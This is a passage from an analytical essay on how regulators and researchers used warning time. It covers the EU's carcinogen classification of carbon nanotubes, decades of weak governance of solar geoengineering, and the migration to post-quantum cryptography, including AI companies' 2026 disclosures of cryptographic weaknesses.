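In March 2022 the agency's risk committee supported classifying some of these tubes as carcinogens. JBCE, which represents Japanese companies in Europe, objected that only one type, MWNT-7, deserved even the weaker label of suspected carcinogen. The European Commission found that industry's objections did not cast doubt on the committee's analysis. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/2564* (2024) puts the tubes in category 1B, for substances that regulators presume, mainly from animal experiments, to cause cancer in people.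 The classification began to apply on 1 May 2026, eighteen years after the mouse study. It brings the tubes under EU workplace law on carcinogens, so employers must replace them where technically possible and otherwise limit workers' exposure.

The classification covers tubes at least 5 micrometres long and 30 nanometres wide. Thinner tubes bend and tangle more easily. Regulators have therefore adopted the distinction Poland's team found in mice between long, stiff tubes and short or tangled ones. *Carbon Nanotubes and Other Engineered Nanoparticles Induced Pathophysiology on Mesothelial Cells* cites later work with silver wires in which fibres began to get trapped at a length of about 5 micrometres.

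The years of research improved the rule. If the EU had classified nanotubes in 2008, it would have had little evidence that they cause cancer in animals. That February, Takagi and colleagues had reported mesotheliomas in mice after injecting multi-walled nanotubes into the abdomen, but the mice were deficient in p53, a gene that suppresses tumours. Regulators would also have had less evidence for deciding which lengths of nanotube to cover. But the main animal results were available by 2016, and the next ten years went mostly to evaluation, consultation, drafting and a transition period. If those steps had taken half as long, the EU could probably have had the same rule by about 2021. Employers could have acted earlier anyway, since they can enclose a process and filter the air without knowing exactly how a fibre causes disease.

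This was still quick compared with asbestos. *Assessment of the Carcinogenicity of Carbon Nanotubes in the Respiratory System* dates the first descriptions of lung damage in asbestos workers to 1898 and the link with lung cancer to 1935. The International Agency for Research on Cancer declared asbestos a human carcinogen in 1977. Toxicologists studying nanotubes could build on that work, and the EU acted without a visible disaster or other obvious focusing event.

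Nobody knows whether the rules came in time because, as with CFCs, the damage may not be visible until decades after exposure. Mesothelioma generally appears 30 to 40 years after exposure to asbestos. If nanotubes behave similarly, workers who inhaled them in 2008 would fall ill around 2038 to 2048, so a lack of cases in 2026 would not be reassuring.

### Whether funded foresight made a difference

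Nanotechnology gave supporters of anticipatory governance an unusually good opportunity to test their approach, which combines foresight with public involvement. The National Science Foundation funded a Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, directed by David Guston, who advocates the approach. Its staff mapped where the research was going, studied what scientists and the public valued, organised discussions between them, and assessed what people learned. They also worked in laboratories, encouraging researchers to consider questions such as which of several suitable molecules would do least harm to the environment.

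In March 2008 the centre brought together members of the public at six sites across the country for a month of discussion about nanotechnology and human enhancement. Participants were optimistic before and after, but became noticeably more concerned about risks, unequal access and economic effects. The discussions are good evidence that ordinary people can deal with a difficult technical subject and change their minds about it, but they do not show that any company changed a product or any agency changed a rule.

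In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the harsher criticism that ethicists were treating speculative futures as if they were about to happen, and so using up attention that present problems needed. The attention paid to grey goo fits his complaint. His criticism applies less well to the laboratory work, which dealt with choices researchers were making at the time. A chemist who picks a safer molecule after such a conversation has prevented some harm, although counting these cases would be almost impossible. Guston and his colleagues promised only to make the people developing the technology more aware of their choices, not to steer the technology itself, and this modest aim is hard to test.

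The European classification of nanotubes came from toxicology and an existing chemicals law, and would probably have looked much the same without any citizens' forums. A better argument for funded foresight is Maynard's employer, the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a policy group in Washington. Maynard, its chief science adviser, worked on the mouse study as well as publicising it, so the group was helping to produce evidence that regulators could use. The Responsible Nano Forum put the broader doubt about early advice into the title of its 2009 reflections on the British report, *A beacon or just a landmark?*

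The American programme that the 2003 Act put into law still exists, and its funding since 2001 totals nearly $47 billion, including the 2026 request. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) shows how much of the recent money goes to "responsible development", the category that includes health and environmental safety.

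| Fiscal year | Total ($ million) | Responsible development ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | 2,248.3 | 53.9 | 2.4% |
| 2025, estimated | 2,122.4 | 49.1 | 2.3% |
| 2026, requested | 1,449.1 | 15.5 | 1.1% |

The 2026 budget request would cut funding for the whole programme by about a third and for responsible development by more than two thirds. It includes nothing for nanotechnology work at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which received $8 million for that work in 2025. In 2013 the institute recommended a limit on carbon nanotubes in workplace air, but American employers are still not required to follow it.

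## Geoengineering: decades of warning and little agreed authority

European regulators were slow to act on carbon nanotubes, but they had a chemicals law to act under. Nobody has comparable authority over solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. Advisers to the US president suggested a version of it in 1965. Sixty-one years later, governments still have not agreed on who may test it, who may use it, or who could make others stop.

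### Cheap to start, dangerous to stop

The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it turns into tiny sulphate particles that reflect sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991 and cooled the Earth's surface by about half a degree Celsius the following year.

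The Dutch atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen used that eruption to estimate how much sulphur people would need. Six months afterwards, about 6 million tonnes of sulphur remained in the stratosphere, with a cooling effect of 4.5 watts per square metre. Crutzen (2006), in *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections*, scaled this down:

4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75 watts per square metre for each million tonnes

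1.4 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.9 million tonnes

The 1.4 watts is the extra warming he expected if governments cleaned up air pollution, because that pollution also reflects sunlight. The particles fall out of the stratosphere after one or two years, so someone would have to add 1–2 million tonnes every year. He put the cost at $25–50 billion a year, when the world's military spending was close to $1,000 billion. Offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide would take 5.3 million tonnes in the stratosphere, which would cost roughly $65–130 billion a year at the same price per tonne. Some later cost estimates are much lower. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, puts the cost at $1–10 billion a year and the possible benefit at $1–10 trillion.

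A single country could pay for the whole programme at such prices, and many people worry that one will. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature, so the fear may be exaggerated.

The direct cost also leaves out any damage. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection on the politics of geoengineering, notes that injection could start to lower the average temperature within months, but that cooling the planet this way would unavoidably change rainfall too. For some regions, climate models differ even on whether rainfall would rise or fall. Sulphate particles also help chlorine destroy ozone. Crutzen thought this risk fairly small, partly because chlorine was already declining under the Montreal Protocol.

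The most serious danger is in stopping. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, while the particles last a year or two. If people used particles to offset fifty years of growing warming and then stopped abruptly, perhaps because of a war, much of that warming would arrive far faster than ecosystems or farmers could adapt. Researchers call this termination shock.

Crutzen considered the particles' short life a safety feature, because people could stop if they noticed bad side effects and the atmosphere would recover within a few years. That is true early on, when the particles are offsetting little warming, but stopping becomes more dangerous with each year of use while emissions rise. This would happen even if nobody had a financial stake in the technology, unlike the entrenchment that Collingridge described.

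Any serious harm is therefore still in the future, because it would require a fleet that nobody has built. Termination shock would also require many years of large-scale use after that.

### The research taboo

In a 1965 report, the President's Science Advisory Committee suggested spreading reflective particles over the oceans to counteract greenhouse warming. In 1983 the EPA considered injecting sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and judged it too uncertain. In 1992 the National Academy of Sciences argued that such methods might be cheaper and easier to coordinate than widespread cuts in emissions. The political scientist Ina Möller recounts this history in *Different Takes* (2026), a set of reflections on SRM360, a website about geoengineering.

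Governments have had thirty years of lead time, counting from 1996, when the journal *Climatic Change* published papers from a symposium on whether humanity could or should engineer the climate, including work on the legal and ethical problems. That is a better starting date than the 1965 report, because the report was a proposal.

Few scientists took up the subject. *Mapping the landscape of climate engineering* (Oldham, Szerszynski and colleagues, 2014) searched a large database of scientific literature and found only 16 publications on solar geoengineering from 1990 to 2007. Ben Kravitz, now a climate modeller at Indiana University, entered the field in 2007 and read every published paper on geoengineering in a couple of days.

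Many researchers say the subject was taboo in those years. In *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026), the climate scientist Jessica Wan explains that the main reason was a fear that governments would cut emissions less if they thought they had an alternative.

Climate scientists avoided the subject of geoengineering. Unlike the biologists of 1974, they never agreed on a list of experiments to defer or on an end date, and they asked nobody to write rules in the meantime.

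### Crutzen's essay

Crutzen had shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on ozone, so climate scientists could not easily dismiss him. He started from the problem that cleaning up air pollution would speed up warming. Sulphate particles near the ground contribute to more than 500,000 premature deaths a year, but they also offset part of the warming from greenhouse gases. Because the particles last about a week near the ground but a year or two in the stratosphere, releasing a small fraction of the sulphur there could replace the lost cooling.

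Paul Crutzen called cutting emissions "by far the preferred way" and described efforts so far as grossly unsuccessful. He said in *Should we flood the air with sulfur?* (Stafford, 2006) that he had doubted climate engineering until about two years earlier, and that "desperation" had driven him to it. He asked for computer modelling first and then, if the results justified it, small tests in the atmosphere. *Climatic Change* printed six critical commentaries alongside his essay.

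Research then grew quickly. Oldham and colleagues count 15 publications on solar geoengineering in 2008, almost as many as in the previous eighteen years combined, and 49 in 2013. Their total for all climate engineering rose from 21 in 2007 to 72 in 2008, but most of that increase came from work on removing carbon dioxide from the air, which was not the main subject of Crutzen's essay.

Möller doubts that one essay did all this. Workshops and reports by the US National Research Council, Britain's Tyndall Centre and the US Defense Department had already revived interest in 2003 and 2004. Research would probably have grown without Crutzen, though more slowly. Govindasamy Bala, who began the first climate simulations of the idea with Ken Caldeira in 1999, still thinks the essay changed the field abruptly.

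### What governments and scientists produced

In 2009 a group of British academics led by Steve Rayner at Oxford wrote the Oxford Principles. There are five:

1. Governments should regulate geoengineering as a public good.
2. The public should take part in decisions.
3. Researchers should disclose their plans and publish their results.
4. Independent bodies should assess the effects.
5. Rules should be in place before anyone deploys the technology.

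A House of Commons committee endorsed the Oxford Principles on geoengineering in 2010. In March that year, scientists met at Asilomar, deliberately recalling the 1975 conference there on recombinant DNA, and agreed on further voluntary principles. But geoengineering had no counterpart to the NIH to enforce them.

Governments made more progress on ocean fertilisation, which means adding iron or other nutrients to the sea so that plankton grow, absorb carbon dioxide and carry some of it down when they die. Scientists ran two such experiments in 2002, and companies hoped to sell carbon credits for it. In May 2008, after a campaign led by the ETC Group, the members of the UN biodiversity convention asked governments to prevent ocean fertilisation until there was enough scientific evidence to justify it. That October, the parties to the London Convention and its Protocol, the treaties on dumping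 waste at sea, decided to allow it only for legitimate research. In 2010 they adopted a procedure for assessing research proposals.

Also in 2010, the biodiversity convention's members extended their request to all climate geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, except small studies in controlled settings. Many people call this decision a de facto moratorium, but it is not legally binding, and the United States is not a party to the convention. The members reaffirmed it by consensus in 2024 and urged governments to implement it, according to the ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024).

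In July 2012 a Canadian venture put about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific, hoping to revive salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. People argued over whether this broke the existing decisions. Fifteen months later, on 18 October 2013, the parties to the London Protocol adopted the *2013 Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* (2013), which would prohibit listed kinds of marine geoengineering, except for research with a permit. The dumping probably made a binding rule look more urgent, but the parties were building on five years of work.

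The amendment is still not binding. A change to the Protocol takes effect only after two-thirds of the parties accept it, as the notes to an earlier change, *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol*, explain. Britain accepted the 2013 amendment first, and few countries followed. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which hosts the two treaties, still describes in *Marine geoengineering* what will happen "when in force". At their 2025 meeting, twelve years after the amendment, the parties drew up a plan to get more ratifications, and the IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* reports that countries were again reminded to accept it.

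Switzerland tried twice to get the UN Environment Assembly, where all UN member states discuss the environment, to take up geoengineering. In 2019 it proposed a resolution requesting little more than a UN assessment of the technologies and how governments might control them, but withdrew it after the United States and Saudi Arabia objected. In 2024 it proposed an expert group on solar geoengineering. Some African governments wanted a commitment not to use the technology, other countries wanted more research, and the proposal also failed.

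| Year | Measure | Content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Oxford Principles | Openness, public participation, rules before deployment | Voluntary |
| 2010 | Biodiversity convention decision | No geoengineering that may affect biodiversity, except small controlled studies | Not binding |
| 2013 | London Protocol amendment | Permits for research; other listed marine geoengineering prohibited | Binding once in force, which it was not in 2025 |
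| 2019 | UN Environment Assembly draft | UN assessment of the technologies | Not adopted |
| 2024 | UN Environment Assembly draft | Expert group on solar geoengineering | Not adopted |

A 1977 treaty prohibits hostile modification of the environment but does not stop a country from trying to cool the planet for peaceful purposes.

Ocean fertilisation was easier to regulate because it involves putting material into the sea, which was already covered by a treaty with regular meetings and scientific advisers. Governments also had specific commercial ventures to respond to. For stratospheric geoengineering, they had no obvious treaty to amend and, until recently, no companies to worry about.

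### Harvard withdraws and investors arrive

Harvard scientists spent years preparing SCoPEx, an experiment that would have used a balloon to release at most a couple of kilograms of particles in the stratosphere and measure how they behaved. In 2021 they planned a first flight in northern Sweden to test the equipment, without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them, and an advisory committee recommended waiting. Harvard cancelled the experiment in 2024.

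The opponents were concerned about what might follow a release of a couple of kilograms of mineral dust, which could not itself have harmed anyone. Oldham and colleagues describe the worry that research is a step towards deployment, because money, patents and careers build up around it. Hundreds of researchers have backed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a campaign that opposes "planetary techno-fixes" as a climate policy and calls on governments to stop funding their development.

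Britain, by contrast, is spending £56.8 million through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to find out whether any method of cooling the climate could ever be feasible, safe and governable. ARIA funds a few small outdoor experiments on questions that researchers cannot answer with models. In one, listed for 2026–2028 in SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*, a balloon will carry a box of mineral dust to an altitude of between 15 and 22 kilometres. The box will open to expose the dust to stratospheric conditions for up to a few weeks. The team will then return the dust to the laboratory without releasing any of it.

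Private companies have been less willing to wait. Make Sunsets, a small American start-up, launches weather balloons filled partly with sulphur dioxide and sells "Cooling Credits" to the public. It releases far too little sulphur dioxide to affect the climate, but its early launches in Mexico led the Mexican government to announce in January 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments. The company may not last. Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, reported in December that it had thirteen months of cash left.

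Stardust Solutions is a more serious venture. Three Israeli physicists founded it in 2023, and it has raised $75 million (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). It wants to sell to governments and has hired a Washington lobbying firm to seek regulation and contracts. It is trying to patent its particles, which are made of silica and calcium carbonate and which it suggests would be safer than sulphates.

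The company's record on openness is mixed. SRM360's *Stardust* cites a 2023 presentation to investors that described low-altitude outdoor tests the public had not heard about. Stardust says it was only checking measuring equipment, using materials such as the white smoke from air shows. It reportedly has no current plans for outdoor tests. In April 2026 the company announced that it would publish its scientific work and share more about its particles with the public (Stardust, 2026). It also argued that people should stop debating whether to research the technology and discuss what a safe version would look like. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026), an article co-written by Stardust's co-founder Amyad Spector and published in December on the legal site Lawfare, proposes engineered particles as a way to develop the measurements that any decision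 would require. The proposal may be good science, but it also supports the kind of product Stardust makes.

Geoengineering is becoming respectable. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberate climate intervention. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that they were still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

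### American states ban it

The US federal government has little power over geoengineering. A 1972 law requires anyone who modifies the weather to report it to NOAA, but the agency cannot forbid the activity. In February 2026 government auditors estimated that 78% of initial reports contained at least one error. NOAA had not designed its forms to collect information on solar geoengineering. The White House's 2023 research framework imposes no obligations. The EPA has demanded information from at least one start-up and reviewed its own powers, but has issued no rules specific to solar geoengineering.

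Hester and Segall (2026), in *The Case Against Blanket Bans*, count 133 bills introduced in 38 US state legislatures since 2023 to prohibit solar geoengineering, weather modification or both. Most failed, but Tennessee enacted a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Violating Florida's ban is a felony punishable by a fine of up to $100,000.

These rules are binding, but decades of scientific warning did little to bring them about. Much of the support comes from people who believe that the trails behind ordinary aircraft contain chemicals the government sprays in secret. Florida's airports must now report every month on aircraft that might carry weather-modification equipment, and residents can report anything suspicious in the sky on a state website. Hester and Segall found no documented violations, because nobody had attempted the banned activity there. They are not neutral,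 since they favour a permit system that would allow small experiments and stop large unauthorised releases. Still, a state that bans everything can't demand monitoring and disclosure from permit applicants. Balloon companies can also launch from another state, and particles in the stratosphere spread around the world wherever they are released.

### Useful restraint or wasted years?

Defenders of the taboo think it kept governments focused on cutting emissions, but this is hard to see in the figures. Emissions rose during the taboo and kept rising afterwards. By 2025, carbon dioxide emissions were more than 25% above their 2006 level, an average rise of a little over 1% a year, compared with the 2% rise in 2001–2002 that Crutzen had complained about. Growth therefore did not obviously speed up once scientists began discussing geoengineering. The discussion may still have weakened efforts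 to cut emissions, with cheaper wind and solar power hiding the effect. No government has yet had a working form of geoengineering either, and the temptation to rely on it would be much stronger if one did.

The taboo probably did not prevent deployment either, since nobody was about to deploy the technology. Its defenders have a stronger case when they point to the lack of vested interests. Oldham and colleagues found just 28 original patent filings related to solar geoengineering by the end of 2013, and there was almost no industry. In Collingridge's terms, the technology was still easy to steer, and scientists understood its main hazards in outline. Restraint had kept governments' options open, and it was an unusually good time to agree on rules. But they produced only one non-binding decision covering the technology before companies such as Stardust arrived.

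Critics of the taboo say it prevented the research needed to write rules. Korzekwa, for example, thinks scientists lack evidence on safety because people have opposed even small experiments. The 2010 biodiversity decision is somewhat self-defeating, since it tells governments to wait for an adequate scientific basis that few people were allowed or willing to build. The loss of SCoPEx also left scientists knowing less, because models depend on assumptions about how particles clump and spread that only measurements can check.

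But the critics overstate the harm done by the early silence. Some of the best evidence came from the eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which scientists studied in detail without calling it geoengineering research. Crutzen took his estimates of cooling and ozone loss from work on volcanoes. The taboo has also been weak since about 2008. Scientists have since compared many climate models. Social scientists have worked alongside them on the politics and ethics from the start of the first large programmes, which Mark Lawrence, one of Crutzen's original commentators, considers unusual. This research has not led to a treaty, and in 2019 governments could not agree to commission a summary of it.

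More research might not settle the disputes that matter most to governments. Some of the uncertainty about regional rainfall comes from natural variation in the climate, which better models cannot remove. The disagreement in 2024 was mainly about whether the world should keep the technology as an option. The cloning talks also failed over a question that scientists could not answer.

If the idea had first appeared in 1996 instead of 1965, almost nothing would be different today, because the early reports led to no rules and few people built on them. Losing the years since 2006 would matter more. Scientists would know far less about what the particles might do, and the parties to the London Protocol would have no procedure for judging ocean experiments. But most of the useful work on international rules took place between 2008 and 2013. In the next thirteen years, governments reaffirmed one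 decision, failed to bring an amendment into force and rejected two modest proposals.

The Montreal Protocol's scientific panel continues to produce relevant knowledge and is covering stratospheric aerosol injection in its 2026 assessment, according to NOAA. Governments could ask it to monitor the technology, much as they used the treaty on ocean dumping to address ocean fertilisation. But the panel's task is to protect ozone, so a country that wanted to cool the planet could accept its advice on ozone while ignoring others' objections about rainfall.

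## Quantum-safe encryption: a technical replacement built before the threat arrived

In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor found a method by which a large quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that the internet has relied on for decades. Thirty-two years later nobody has built such a computer, and official replacements for the encryption have existed since 2024. Cryptographers developed them without a treaty, whereas governments could not agree even on a UN assessment of geoengineering. But much of the world's equipment still relies on the old encryption, and in December 2026 the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of it.

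### What Shor's algorithm does

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap. Each user has a public key, which anyone can see, and a private key. The two are mathematically related, but an ordinary computer would take far too long to work out the private key from the public one. In RSA, a widely used system, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find those primes can compute the private key.

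Shor's algorithm finds the primes by looking for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, pick a smaller number such as 7, and write down the remainders that its successive powers leave when divided by 15:

7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1 …

The pattern repeats every four steps. Half of four is two, and 7 raised to that power is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5, so 15 = 3 × 5.

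For a number hundreds of digits long, the pattern takes so long to repeat that an ordinary computer cannot find its length. A quantum computer can hold a combination of very many powers. Reading it directly would give only one power, at random, so Shor added a step that largely cancels out the wrong lengths and reinforces the right one. An ordinary computer can then do the remaining arithmetic.

A version of the same method solves the discrete logarithm problem, which underlies the other common public-key systems, including those that use elliptic curves. According to the encyclopedia article *Post-quantum cryptography*, quantum computers were still not powerful enough to break widely used encryption in 2026.

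Future quantum computers threaten messages sent today. Most internet connections use public-key encryption only to agree on a key, then encrypt the content with a faster cipher that quantum computers would weaken but not break. Someone who records the whole exchange could use a quantum computer years later to work out the key and read everything, even if new encryption has been adopted since. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects classified systems, warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose (NSA, 2026).

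Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, are less urgent in this respect because an attacker can forge them only once a capable quantum computer exists.

### Mosca's inequality

The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca turned this problem into a simple test, which he set out in talks and writing around 2015. An organisation's data is exposed if

x + y > z

where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long it will take to replace the encryption, and z is how long it will be until someone has a machine that can break it.

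Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 10 years (x) and needs 10 years to replace its encryption (y), and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption is 15 years away (z). Then x + y is 20, five more than z. A record the hospital sends in year 10, just before it finishes the replacement, must stay secret until year 20, but a spy who has stored it can read it from year 15. Everything the hospital sends between years 5 and 10 can likewise be read before its 10 years of secrecy are over. To avoid this, the hospital would have to finish the replacement by year 5, so it should have started five years ago.

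In most of the other cases, people could treat a distant danger as a reason to wait. Mosca's inequality instead compares the time available with the time the work will take. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that the road to replacing existing encryption was "neither easy nor fast", and that organisations with long-lived secrets had to move earlier than others.

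The weak point of the inequality is that nobody knows z. In April 2015 Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that a quantum computer would break some important public-key system by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031, according to *What is the Mosca-theorem?*, a page by the security company Utimaco. Other predicted dates have kept moving later. In *Postquantum Cryptography and the NIST Competition*, Yang (2022) recalls that the physicist Isaac Chuang predicted in 2004 that quantum computers would arrive in ten to fifteen years. Experts were still giving the same estimate eighteen years later. A manager could reasonably have become sceptical, but the inequality holds for the hospital even if a quantum computer is always 15 years away.

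### Research, then a public competition

Some possible replacements were older than the threat. In 1978 Robert McEliece proposed an encryption system based on error-correcting codes, which Shor's algorithm does not break. In 2005 Oded Regev introduced another basis for encryption, called learning with errors. The attacker has to recover the unknowns in a large set of equations, each with a small random error in its answer. The errors turn an easy problem into one like finding the nearest point of a lattice, a regular grid, in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers later gave the equations a repeating structure, which made the keys much smaller and the calculations faster.

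Governments acted before quantum computers had caused any visible harm. In August 2015 the NSA announced that it planned to move to quantum-resistant algorithms, and in December 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets encryption standards for US civilian agencies, asked the world's cryptographers for proposals. It accepted 69 into the first round and published them so that anyone could attack them. By 2020 it had narrowed the field to seven finalists and eight alternates.

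Researchers were still breaking candidates with ordinary computers late in the selection process. Rainbow was one of three remaining finalists for signatures when, in February 2022, Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, showed that he could recover a secret key for its smallest version in about a weekend on a laptop. That July NIST chose four algorithms and kept four others for further study, including SIKE, which was based on an idea from 2011. Within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of the Belgian university KU Leuven, broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core.

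In August 2024 NIST published three standards for quantum-safe encryption and signatures. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA is for signatures. Both use structured lattices. The third, SLH-DSA, is a slower signature method based on different mathematics. In 2025 NIST also selected HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM.

The years of testing clearly improved the standards. If NIST had chosen its signature standards in 2021, it might have picked Rainbow, and companies would have begun installing a scheme that a laptop could break. The decade after Shor's paper probably mattered less. Much of the mathematics behind the winning designs came after 2004, and cryptographers had other reasons to develop it, so if Shor's paper had appeared ten years later, the standards might still have been ready at about the same time.

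### Deadlines and migration

A 2022 US presidential memorandum set 2035 as the target for moving federal systems to the new encryption. In November 2024, NIST published a draft plan to discourage weaker versions of the old public-key systems, such as 2,048-bit RSA, after 2030 and to disallow all the old systems after 2035.

The US government then shortened the schedule for its most important systems. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed on 22 June, sets deadlines of the end of 2030 for quantum-safe key agreement and the end of 2031 for quantum-safe signatures. The Hacker News (2026) calculates that this brings the timetable forward by four to five years. The order covers civilian agencies' high-value and high-impact systems, while classified systems have a separate schedule. It does not directly bind private companies,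 but it directs officials to propose a rule requiring government contractors to comply by the end of 2030.

Ordinary web traffic has moved quickly to post-quantum encryption. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, reported in late October 2025 that just over half of the human traffic it saw used this encryption. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), put the share of UK internet traffic at about 70% in December 2026.

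These figures make the migration look more complete than it is. A few companies control the main browsers and many of the largest websites, so they can protect a lot of traffic with a software update. Factory controllers and military radios add almost nothing to the traffic count, so the figures barely reflect whether they have migrated. The percentages also leave out signatures, which are much further behind than the way connections agree on keys.

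### Anthropic's attack on lattices

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published mathematical results about lattices that included a new quantum attack. It had shared them two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

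n^(poly(k) · log n)

Here n measures the size of each structured block in the equations, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is a polynomial in k. If k stays fixed and n grows, the time grows far more slowly than the exponential rate cryptographers had expected. A designer who relied on larger blocks for security would therefore get much less security than planned.

NIST's standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, instead keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks. For their smallest versions, the panel estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are already impractical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

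The result still matters for the long term. CIRG expects improvements to it soon but cannot say whether they will make the actual standards easier to break. Anthropic said its findings "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (quoted in Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating pattern of structured ones but are less efficient.

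The panel recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources. It advised organisations to use the highest security level they can and to combine schemes based on different mathematics. It urged NIST to standardise more alternatives "even at some cost in efficiency". NIST's two main standards both rely on problems involving structured lattices, so a serious advance against those problems could weaken both.

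### The weaknesses nobody will describe

Two days after Anthropic's publication, the NSA advised operators of classified and military systems to speed up their transition immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US bodies added that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

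In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some existing cryptography while testing unreleased models. These discoveries are separate from the work on lattices and do not affect NIST's new standards. Neither company named the algorithms or published its methods.

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) noticed that the NSA's technical guidance listed the common 256-bit elliptic curves among the algorithms operators should find in their systems, but not RSA or a larger curve called P-384. He inferred that the smaller curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that the attack ran on ordinary computers, since the agencies mentioned no breakthrough in building quantum ones.

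Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure what the list shows, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and large RSA keys. The same choices would therefore have appeared with or without a new attack. This is a good objection to Valsorda's main clue. His conclusion has some further support, but it is hearsay. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, one of the smaller curves, was broken. Even this would not mean that anyone can read P-256 traffic today, because cryptographers may call a system broken if an attack is merely faster than it should be.

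If Valsorda is right, z in Mosca's inequality must be the time until any method can break the encryption, and the first such method may not use a quantum computer. NIST's 2024 draft would have allowed P-256 until 2035.

### Whether the preparation held

So far the new standards have held. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in the standards. Soghoian points out that NIST's statement appears to refer only to the published work on lattices. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the undisclosed weaknesses are, say the standards do not have them.

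That protection came partly from preparing for quantum computers. Shor's algorithm solves both factoring and discrete logarithms, so designers had to build the replacements on other mathematics. A new attack on the old problems, even one that needed no quantum computer, was therefore unlikely to work against the new systems.

Officials differed slightly on how fast organisations should move. NIST told them to accelerate aggressively, and Soghoian reports that it will soon publish an earlier schedule for retiring the old algorithms. After the lattice papers, the NCSC advised organisations to continue on its existing timetable (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). It kept that timetable after the NSA's warning, with the highest-priority systems due to move by the end of 2030. But Whitehouse told journalists that the dates "aren't optional"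 and that some people had treated them as more optional than the NCSC intended.

In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the American urgency because the new algorithms are all relatively young. One of them, SIKE, gives good reason to take that concern seriously, since it went unbroken for eleven years and was then broken in an hour. Hybrid encryption, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both, addresses much of the problem for key agreement. Valsorda notes that the NSA now explicitly accepts a widely available hybrid of this kind, contrary to its earlier recommendations.

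### Why cryptographers could use the time

The threat was unusually well defined. Shor's paper identified the mathematical problems that a quantum computer would solve, so cryptographers knew from the start which systems they had to replace and which problems the replacements could not rely on. Advocates of rules for nanotechnology, by contrast, had to guess what the dangerous machine would look like.

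Cryptographers could also test a proposed solution before anyone relied on it. Researchers gain prestige by breaking a rival's design, and others can easily check a successful attack. These tests removed bad candidates, but they cannot prove that a system is safe. SIKE, for example, survived for years before researchers broke it. It is unclear whether AI safety has a comparable test.

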